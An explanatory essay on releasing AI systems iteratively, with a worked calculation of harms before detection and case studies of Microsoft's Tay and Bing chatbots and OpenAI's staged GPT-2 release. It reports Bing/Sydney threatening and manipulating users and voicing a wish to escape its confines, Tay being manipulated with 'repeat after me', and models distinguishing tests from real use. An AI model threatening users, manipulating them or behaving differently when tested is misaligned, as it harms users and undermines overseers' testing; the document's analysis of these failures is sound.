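# Improving AI systems in public use: what developers learn from real users and what it costs the people exposed

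## What it means to improve an AI system in public, and the arithmetic of exposure

Iterative deployment is the deliberate policy of releasing an AI system, learning from its use, changing it and releasing it again. Developers of chatbots, image generators and automated cars have all worked this way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists the practice among its safety principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025. Supporters argue that no closed test can replace real use. Critics reply that developers foresaw many of the failures, or could have, and that people who never volunteered bear the harm.

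Deploying a system means making it available to people who use it for their own purposes. A student who asks a chatbot about a tax form is using a deployed product, while engineers who question the same chatbot to find its faults are testing it. Iteration is the cycle that follows deployment, in which the developer gathers evidence of how the system behaves, changes something, and releases the new version to users. The change may be as large as retraining the model or as small as rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

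Every software company patches its products after launch, but an AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. So when developers release a model, they are still partly finding out how it behaves.

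### From the developer's staff to everyone

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a scale of access. At one end, only the developer can access the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. At the other, anyone can download every part of it, including the training data. Most cases that matter for public testing lie in between, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides who may send it requests.

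In closed testing, staff, contractors or invited outsiders test a system before the public has access. The developer's own staff usually go first, followed by invited testers, some of whom do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system fail. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes giving outside auditors and expert red-teamers access before the general public. Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, but a test that finds no faults proves little. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources, and that results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds.

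Selected customers get access next. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, chosen group of companies that build products on the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. If a flaw turns up at that point, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Giving access only to selected users, with no commitment to widen it, is called a limited release. A staged release widens access in planned steps, with a decision at each step on whether to continue. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) uses "staged release" differently, to mean releasing larger and more powerful versions of a model in turn, with time between them to watch how people use each one. The two kinds of staging address different risks, because risk depends on both how many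 people use a model and how powerful it is.

Consumer products add a stage that older industries mostly lack, in which the developer can switch a new version on for one user in a hundred and leave everyone else on the old one. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as phased deployment and adds that running several versions at once is complex and expensive. The same setup supports an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It also makes a rollback quick, because the developer can withdraw the new version and send users back to an earlier one.

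A developer learns from an A/B test only about what it chose to measure. If the test measures how much users like the answers, the winner may well be a sycophantic version, one that tends to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

After a release to a percentage of users comes a release to everyone, which is the last stage for a hosted product. A developer can go one step further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. This step belongs last even when fewer people download a model than would use a popular chatbot, because the release cannot be rolled back. With hosted access, as Solaiman explains, the developer can track activity, limit the number of requests and revoke accounts. It can do none of this with a downloaded model, and users can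 disable the safety controls more easily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the developer has to settle before release whatever it cannot change afterwards, and has to judge the model as it will behave once somebody removes its safeguards. The framework also reports that the difference in dangerous capability between the intact model and the one without safeguards grows with the model's size.

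One technical specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed a cautious order of release: research papers and an outline of the design, then an API or a trial page, then the weights. Developers have not always managed to keep to such an order, because weights can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days. Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers and others it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues record that the weights were circulating publicly a week later.

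### Why release before the system is finished?

OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment are that it teaches the developer about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from the technology.

The first reason has the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues say that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail, because people use general-purpose systems in too many ways. They cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts, so a developer that looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

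*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, gives three reasons why tests before release can fail to show how a model will behave in public use. Test suites cover too few kinds of use. Their questions are deliberately difficult or hostile, so the results are a poor guide to how often a failure will occur in ordinary conversation. And models can often tell a test from real use. When the researchers had a model sort transcripts into tests and genuine conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of every kind of conventional test as a test, compared with about 5% of real conversations. This does not by itself show that the model behaved better in the tests, but it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

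Developers can also be wrong about what to test for. Looking back on its first two years of letting outside programmers build on its language models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it would not have learned this from research alone. OpenAI has an interest in releasing products, but its claim is plausible on its face. Seger and colleagues, writing from outside the company, also say that wide use exposes a system to contexts its developers could not have tested or even imagined.

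The argument about adaptation is harder to check. The claim is that schools, banks and courts cope better with a run of modest improvements than with one large shock, and that early notice lets them strengthen whatever the new capability threatens. Seger and colleagues say only that feedback and staged release may help with this. OpenAI is more confident because it assumes that AI progress is continuous and that developers can learn from each system about the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the policy works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. A developer that skips from one model to a very different one loses much of what it learned from the first.

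An AI system helps nobody while its release is delayed. Seger and colleagues mention people who cannot easily reach a doctor and could get medical advice from an AI tool, and people with little schooling who could use a chatbot to draft a formal complaint. Safety tests rarely measure what these people lose by waiting. But the benefits do not always depend on giving everyone access. The same paper gives the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could repurpose to find new poisons. Few people need to operate such a system, so a small licensed group could run it and everyone could still get the medicines.

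### The case against

The plainest objection to iterative deployment is that somebody has to be harmed by a failure before the developer learns to fix it. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports reactions to OpenAI's statement. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry could do it. His claim about other industries is overstated, since drug makers keep discovering rare side effects after a drug is on sale. But by then the drug has been tested on volunteers, under a regulator who could refuse it.

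An AI system's failures can also harm bystanders, people who do not use the system, such as a pedestrian in front of an automated car or a woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image generator. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties rather than on the developer, so the developer has less reason to prevent them than society would want.

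Critics also argue that developers could have found the faults without public use. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, told Nolan that OpenAI's philosophy was an excuse for releasing products without first testing them properly in isolation. Whether he is right depends on whether each failure was foreseeable, meaning that the developer knew of it or could have found it with tests available at the time. The general argument for iterative deployment does not settle that. Some failures are impossible to predict, but that does not excuse a developer for missing one that a competent tester would have found quickly.

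A developer that holds a model back for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Under that pressure, "we learn by releasing" can become a reason to release whenever the product is ready to sell. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, saw the beginnings of this in the company's statement. He objected that it placed the burden of proof on the cautious, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone listened, while the company would otherwise "just keep shipping". Marcus went further and accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting profit before safety. Neither man's remark proves what drove any particular release, for which the documents and dates of individual cases are better evidence.

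Finally, some harm is permanent. Correcting a model cannot bring back someone who has died or recall an intimate image that strangers have copied. Supporters of wide access accept that it may sometimes need limits. Seger and colleagues describe the value of feedback, but they also argue that responsible deployment may require restricting access where misuse is likely to be severe. OpenAI says it may limit future high-risk models to trusted users or controlled settings, or release a model's outputs but not the model itself. People still disagree about which systems should be restricted, and who should decide that before the harm occurs.

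### Collingridge's dilemma

Both camps are arguing about a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

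Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on AI may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to reverse. At its best, iterative deployment follows this advice, with developers releasing a little at a time, watching closely and keeping the old version ready. But developers cannot correct model weights once they have published them. A hosted product can also become hard to change as customers build their work around it, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts the operations that rely on the system. A developer that goes from a laboratory to hundreds of millions of users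 within weeks has used up most of Collingridge's early period, when a technology is still easy to change, before it has learned much.

### How many people a failure reaches before anyone notices

How much harm does it take to learn that something is wrong? A short calculation gives a rough answer.

Suppose that each use of a system causes harm with probability *p*. Most harms never come to the developer's attention: the person does not complain, or does not connect the injury with the system, or complains to someone else. Call the share that does reach the developer, and that the developer recognises for what it is, the noticing rate, *d*. A single use then produces a noticed harm with probability *pd*, and fails to produce one with probability 1 − *pd*. If uses are independent of each other, the chance that *n* uses in a row produce no noticed harm is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The chance of noticing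 at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − *pd*)^*n* has to fall to 0.05. When *pd* is small, (1 − *pd*)^*n* is very nearly e^(−*npd*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So the developer needs *npd* to be about 3. The expected number of harms in *n* uses is *np*. Dividing both sides of *npd* = 3 by *d* gives

expected harms = *np* = 3/*d*.

A developer that wants to be 95% sure of noticing a failure in use has to let about 3/*d* harms happen, whatever the failure's probability *p*. A rarer failure takes longer to cause that many harms, but the number stays the same because each harm has probability *d* of being noticed, however many harmless uses come between harms. On average, the first harm noticed is number 1/*d*, and being 95% sure of noticing one takes about three times as many.

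This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of staging. A chatbot has 100 million daily users, and a new version harms one person per 100,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using the chatbot on one day. The developer notices one harm in 50 (*d* = 1/50). It then needs four days to complete a rollback, because staff must confirm the report, find the cause, agree to act and restore the old version. The developer reaches a 95% chance of having noticed at least one harm after about 150 harms, or 15 million user-days.

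| | Release to 1% of users | Release to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed each day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Harms per day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time to a 95% chance of noticing | 15 days | 3.6 hours |
| Expected harms by then | 150 | 150 |
| Further harms during the four-day rollback | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | 190 | 4,150 |

Both releases cause 150 harms before the developer discovers the problem, though the small one spreads them over two weeks. Nearly all the advantage of staging comes after discovery, while the developer knows about the problem but has not yet removed it. To reduce the harm before discovery, the developer has to raise *d*, for instance by giving people an easy way to complain and having staff read the complaints. If it noticed one harm in 10, the 150 harms would fall to 30 for both releases.

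Staging also does little against very rare failures. Suppose the same chatbot harms one person per 10 million user-days. In a 15-day trial on 1% of users, there is about a 3% chance that anyone notices a harm. The developer will almost certainly see nothing, conclude that the version is safe and extend it to everyone, and the 150 harms will then occur at full scale, at ten a day. That may be tolerable if the failure upsets people, but not if it kills them.

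A closed test follows the same formula with different numbers. Nobody outside gets hurt, and examiners can check every answer, so *d* may come close to 1, but the developer lacks *n*. If a user-day stands for one test conversation, finding the first failure with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 realistic conversations, which is feasible when software checks the answers. Williams and colleagues analysed some 1.3 million using deployment simulation, a method that replays past users' conversations through an unreleased model to predict how it will behave in use. Finding the rarer failure would take 30 million. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; by the formula, the chance is a little below 10%. All of this assumes that the test resembles real use, which supporters of iterative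 deployment doubt.

The calculation treats harms as independent events, but in practice they cluster, because users copy each other's tricks and one fault may strike the same kind of person repeatedly. The noticing rate also varies from person to person. If a failure shows up mainly in a language that the developer's reviewers do not read, *d* may be one in a thousand, and the number of harms in the calculation rises to 3,000. Harms to bystanders are also likely to go unnoticed more often, since bystanders have no account or report button and may never learn which system was involved. Sycophancy is also hard to detect, because the person it harms may be pleased with the answer.

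The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that all harms are equally severe. Adding up 150 harms makes sense if all of them are rude replies, but much less sense if one of them is a suicide. Developers may also notice the mild, common harms first and mistake them for the whole problem.

The formula also assumes that a single report is enough. A large company receives many complaints, most of them minor, and will often wait for a pattern. If it acts only on the tenth noticed harm, the 95% point moves from 150 harms to about 785. The formula also ignores the delay between a harm and its report. If injuries take a month to surface, as they might when a chatbot slowly worsens someone's delusions, the delay adds 300 harms to the example at 1% release and 30,000 at full release. Staging then prevents far more harm than the table shows, provided that the developer keeps the first stage going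 long enough for slow harms to appear.

In any real application, *d* would be the least reliable number. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work. Without such reporting, an outsider can hardly estimate what share of harms a developer sees. The developer itself knows only about the harms it has noticed. To estimate the rest, it has to search for them, for example by checking a random sample of conversations, which would miss harms that leave no trace in the conversation.

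### Four questions for each case

Whether a particular release was defensible depends on facts that differ between systems, so the general arguments cannot settle it. Four questions identify those facts.

1. What did the developer know before release? Internal warnings, test results and earlier failures of similar systems all count. They separate a foreseeable failure from a surprise.
2. What did use reveal? Sometimes the public finds a fault that nobody had imagined. Sometimes it only confirms, at greater cost, what staff had already written down.
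3. Who was harmed, and had they agreed? An adult who signs up to try an experimental product has accepted some risk. A child using the same product, or a bystander who has never heard of it, has not.
4. Would a closed test have found the failure? The test must have been possible at the time, with the tools and money that the developer had, and it must have been likely to catch this failure and not merely one like it.

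## Microsoft's chatbots Tay (2016) and Bing (2023)

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, because users had made it post racist and sexist messages. In February 2023 the company added a much more capable chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot sent some early users threats or declarations of love. Microsoft had tested both products before release. After each failure, its executives argued that private testing could not have been enough.

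### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft hoped people would find its replies amusing. Peter Lee, the corporate vice president who ran Microsoft's research division, described the preparation in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), an apology he posted two days after the launch. His team had added a lot of filtering, run studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Once the team was comfortable with the results, it wanted a bigger audience, and Twitter seemed the logical place to find one.

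Microsoft also had experience with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, released in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a *New York Times* report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with it every day, often after losing a job or a partner. According to Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, XiaoIce had caused no major trouble. But it was a poor guide to Twitter, because people who confide in a chatbot after a break-up want it to stay kind, while many of those who wrote to Tay wanted it to post something shocking publicly.

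Tay posted about 96,000 times in its first 16 hours, by Rivas and colleagues' count, an average of 100 posts a minute. Some of the posts praised Hitler and wished death on feminists. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse the bot's "commenting skills". The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) describes the method, in which a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by a message, and Tay posted the message under its own name.

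That trick explains the posts that users dictated, but not all of the others. eWeek reported that Tay moved from parroting users to generating offensive remarks of its own. Rivas and colleagues say that every conversation went into a database on which the model retrained itself, with no filter to decide what it should learn. If so, a group of hostile users could change how Tay answered everybody else. But they worked from earlier articles and had no access to the system, and their claim is hard to reconcile with Lee's "lot of filtering", unless the filters covered only what Tay posted. Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, and Microsoft has not published a technical account of how Tay learned from its users, or how fast.

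This gap matters for judging whether a closed test would have found the failure. One tester could have found the copying in a minute by typing a slur after "repeat after me". If Tay also learned from what many users told it, a test would have had to imitate many hostile users acting together over several hours. Engineers could have scripted such a test in 2016, but only if they had anticipated the need for it.

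### Was the abuse predictable?

Lee wrote after the episode that to do AI right, "one needs to iterate with many people and often in public forums". He said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Microsoft could have predicted that people would try to misuse Tay, even though nobody can list every trick that thousands of strangers will try. Rivas and colleagues point out that in 2015 Dick Costolo, then the head of Twitter, had acknowledged that his company was bad at dealing with abuse and trolls. A large company's chatbot was an obvious target on a site with that reputation. Rivas and colleagues say the outcome for Tay was certain, which is too strong, since better filters might have held for longer. But if "repeat after me" was a deliberate feature, as they describe it, somebody at Microsoft knew that it was there.

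Lee's argument also leaves open how many people are needed and in which forum. Microsoft could have learned the same thing from a few thousand invited users, a bot that replied in private, or one that posted once a minute while an employee watched. The failure was easy to notice because anyone could read Tay's posts, and journalists soon did. The harm grew because the bot kept posting at full speed until Microsoft switched it off, and a staged release would have limited that harm.

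The people who attacked Tay had chosen to take part, but those who came across the slurs or belonged to the groups Tay insulted had not. The harm was mostly offence, for which Lee apologised, and I know of no report of lasting injury.

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, five days after his apology, the company accidentally put the bot back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then repeatedly posted "You are too fast, please take rest". Rivas and colleagues say that this message appeared in more than 200,000 people's feeds before Microsoft cut off public access to the bot again. Microsoft could have prevented this by reliably separating its test version from the live account, which didn't require learning anything from the public.

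### The Bing preview

Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay a catalysing event for the company. By the time it launched Bing's chatbot, Microsoft had changed how it tested and released products.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which describes the company's safety work and was updated that April, dates the first tests to late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4, the OpenAI language model behind the chatbot, without added safeguards. A multidisciplinary team then red-teamed Bing itself over many rounds, while other testers looked for faults without posing as attackers. Microsoft also automated part of the work. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines that staff had checked against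 human judgements. The document describes the automated system as updated, so parts of it may date from after the launch.

The release was also more cautious. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview to selected users, with a waiting list for everyone else, as the first stage of a release it planned to extend to millions of people within weeks. In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) said it wanted "the critical feedback required to improve our models as we scale". Users had to sign in, and each conversation was private. The model worked from the user's message, the recent conversation, its standing instructions and search results, so a hostile user could steer their own conversation but not dictate posts for the public to read.

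Microsoft still had an embarrassing two weeks. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published a conversation in which Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, and told him that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reported that the exchange lasted two hours and left Roose "deeply unsettled". The chatbot told another user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". The programmer Simon Willison collected such examples in a blog post, and the post drew more than a million visitors, according to his *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023).

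Microsoft's own account, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, reported that people in more than 169 countries had tried the preview and that 71% of the ratings on its answers were a thumbs up, though Bloomberg's report gave 77%. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that its designers had not intended. Microsoft suggested that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The company thought most users would never see the problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

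Outside researchers were less sure of the cause. In WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said the model seemed to have been trained on some dark corners of the internet. The explanations are compatible, since training may have supplied the hostile language and a long or heated conversation may have triggered it.

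On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply. Some users complained, and within days the company allowed 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. On 8 March Microsoft raised the limits to 10 per session and 120 per day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports the next increase, to 15 and 150. Sessions could then reach the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, although its engineers had also been changing the system for weeks.

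The limit was a crude but quick fix. Microsoft kept the product running, cut off the conversations most likely to go wrong, and loosened the limit as it gained confidence. Collingridge recommended this kind of reversible correction.

### Complaints from India before the launch

Scott told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But a user in India had described very similar behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch.

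The user, Deepa Gupta, wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot called Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to or believe her, and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." In another reply, quoted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023), it told her that it did not want her feedback. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found a second user on the forum who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product they meant.

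Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but the evidence that they were is fairly strong. Gupta posted them months before Roose made the name Sydney famous, and they resemble what users saw in February. Microsoft also confirmed that it had begun testing Sydney, a precursor of the new Bing, in India in late 2020.

It is harder to establish who at Microsoft knew. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, first said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reports that he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. On his account, the complaints never reached the people who could act on them. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports instead that the company had spent months trying to fix such responses, which would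 mean that it launched with a fault it knew about and had not finished fixing. The statement Bloomberg quotes is vaguer, and says only that insights from the earlier tests had informed the preview.

The model the Indian users were talking to is also disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He said Microsoft had not obtained approval from a safety board that the two companies shared, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely. The *NZ Herald* carried his account from the *New York Times*. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the test had used any OpenAI model.

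Microsoft has apparently since withdrawn that denial. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that the company confirmed the GPT-4 test in April 2026, after an investigation by the *New Yorker*. A month later, the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think that this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to establish reliable procedures before they built more powerful ones. These reports do not prove that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, since Microsoft had also tested older models under the name Sydney. They also do not confirm Kokotajlo's claim that the board knew of the strange behaviour and let it pass.

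Microsoft's partner OpenAI had also warned it about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses if it built an early version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft's own ethicists had put concerns about the planned chatbot in writing in 2022, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* OpenAI's warning is closer to the threats and declarations of love that Bing went on to produce. The ethicists seem to have been concerned mainly about false and dangerous statements, so their concerns are weaker evidence that anyone expected this behaviour.

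Matsakis thinks that executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Forgiving them for the unread posts is generous, because Microsoft was running a trial, and the purpose of a trial is to collect complaints. Gupta noticed the failure and reported it to the company, but the representative who received her report could not tell what it was about. In the earlier calculation's terms, the noticing rate was low even though the user had done everything she could. Microsoft had evidence of the failure before the launch and did not act on it adequately, either because the report got lost or because somebody decided that the fault could wait.

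### What a hostile or patient tester would have found

Unlike Tay, which needed a hostile tester, Bing needed a patient one. Roose typed for two hours with no special equipment or access to the model's workings, and an employee could have done the same before the launch. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft said that about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. If testers had copied the public's habits, 300 test conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Finding the fault might have taken more conversations, since not every long one went wrong, but testers could also have made every conversation long on purpose.

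Conversation length was probably not the only trigger. By Gupta's account, the chatbot turned rude after an unflattering comparison and got worse when she threatened to report it. That fits Microsoft's second explanation, that the chatbot copied the user's tone, at least as well as the first. An annoyed tester might have found the problem sooner than one trying to extract instructions for a crime.

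Microsoft's testers may not have been looking for behavior like Bing's declaration of love to a married journalist. According to the company's description of its safety work, it measured jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), harmful content and statements unsupported by the search results. The declaration doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Microsoft learned about the effect of very long sessions during the preview, according to the same document. Developers now have tests that run over many turns, though long conversations also played a part in the failures of OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025.

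Public use taught Microsoft some things that would have been hard to learn from a closed test. The company found that people used Bing for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned, and it learned how long ordinary conversations ran. Testers can show that a two-hour conversation goes wrong, but they cannot easily predict how many people will want to have one. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, critically quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi on this kind of learning: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab". He was right that a lab cannot produce a perfect product, but the replies that Gupta and Roose received were a more basic fault, which the company could have looked for with the staff and software it already had.

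The people who joined the February preview had signed up for an unfinished product, and Microsoft told them they were talking to an AI system. By contrast, Madhyamam Online reports that the users in India did not know they were trying out GPT-4, and Matsakis notes that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot there.

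## GPT-2 and OpenAI's first API, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it worried that people might misuse it. It released the model in four sizes over the next nine months, starting with the smallest, while outside researchers studied the larger ones. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, as a hosted service. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment grew out of these two releases. In 2025 the company and its former head of policy research disagreed publicly about what the GPT-2 release had shown.

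### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in fluent English, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. Most of the victims would be people who weren't using GPT-2 themselves, such as the readers of a fake article.

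OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion. In February it did not promise to publish the larger versions, and it announced the staged plan in May.

| 2019 | Largest model the public could download | Larger models still held back |
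|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Three; some news outlets could try a demonstration |
| May | 355 million | Two, which OpenAI shared with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | One, which four research organisations were studying |
| November | 1.5 billion | None |

(Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models.)

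OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. Because it published the weights at each stage, if something went wrong it could only hold back the next model.

### What OpenAI measured between releases

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed articles written by GPT-2. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and sometimes chosen among them, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects a person working with GPT-2, not the model alone. In November OpenAI reported average credibility scores out of 10 of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made the company more inclined to release the full model.

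The Cornell researchers published their methods in an appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), so outsiders can examine them. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran the survey on a different date for each model. In the first stage, 125 people read each version of a story about North Korea. In a group of that size, a result of 72% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A difference of 0.19 on a ten-point scale could easily be chance.

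OpenAI's reasoning in November also has a weakness. Anyone could already download the 774-million model, so it made sense to ask how much the largest one would add. But the score had risen by 0.84 since the 355-million model, and if a developer compares each model only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one without any single increase looking large.

Detection also mattered, because a website that can recognise machine-written text can remove it. OpenAI estimated in August that a useful detector would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and that current methods reached the low to mid-90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the largest model's output. That is too low, because if GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts and the detector was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it would flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people. OpenAI advised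 against using the detector alone and warned that larger models would be harder to detect.

Another partner, a centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism and extremism, investigated deliberate misuse. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen examples) to represent white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors worked on text from fine-tuned models.

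By November, OpenAI had reported "no strong evidence" of misuse by the public. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases. This is weak evidence against misuse, because OpenAI could not monitor the downloaded copies and probably noticed very little of any misuse that occurred. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Most of what OpenAI learned in those nine months therefore came from closed testing. The survey, the propaganda experiment and the work on detectors did not require a public release. Public release did reveal some uses that OpenAI had not listed, such as completing programmers' code, which a tool based on GPT-2 could do by July. The benefits OpenAI had predicted in February were writing assistants, chatbots, translation and speech recognition.

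### What the delay bought

Nolan recounts that critics at the time called OpenAI's fears overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold GPT-2, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. But withholding the model could help only while it was hard to copy, and it did not stay that way for long.

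By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers also held back for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, adopted a similar staged approach, as did the team behind Grover, a text generator from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Connor Leahy, who had built a copy of GPT-2, decided against releasing it because, as he explained in *Addendum*, even an imperfect copy might save someone much of the computing needed for a more powerful one.

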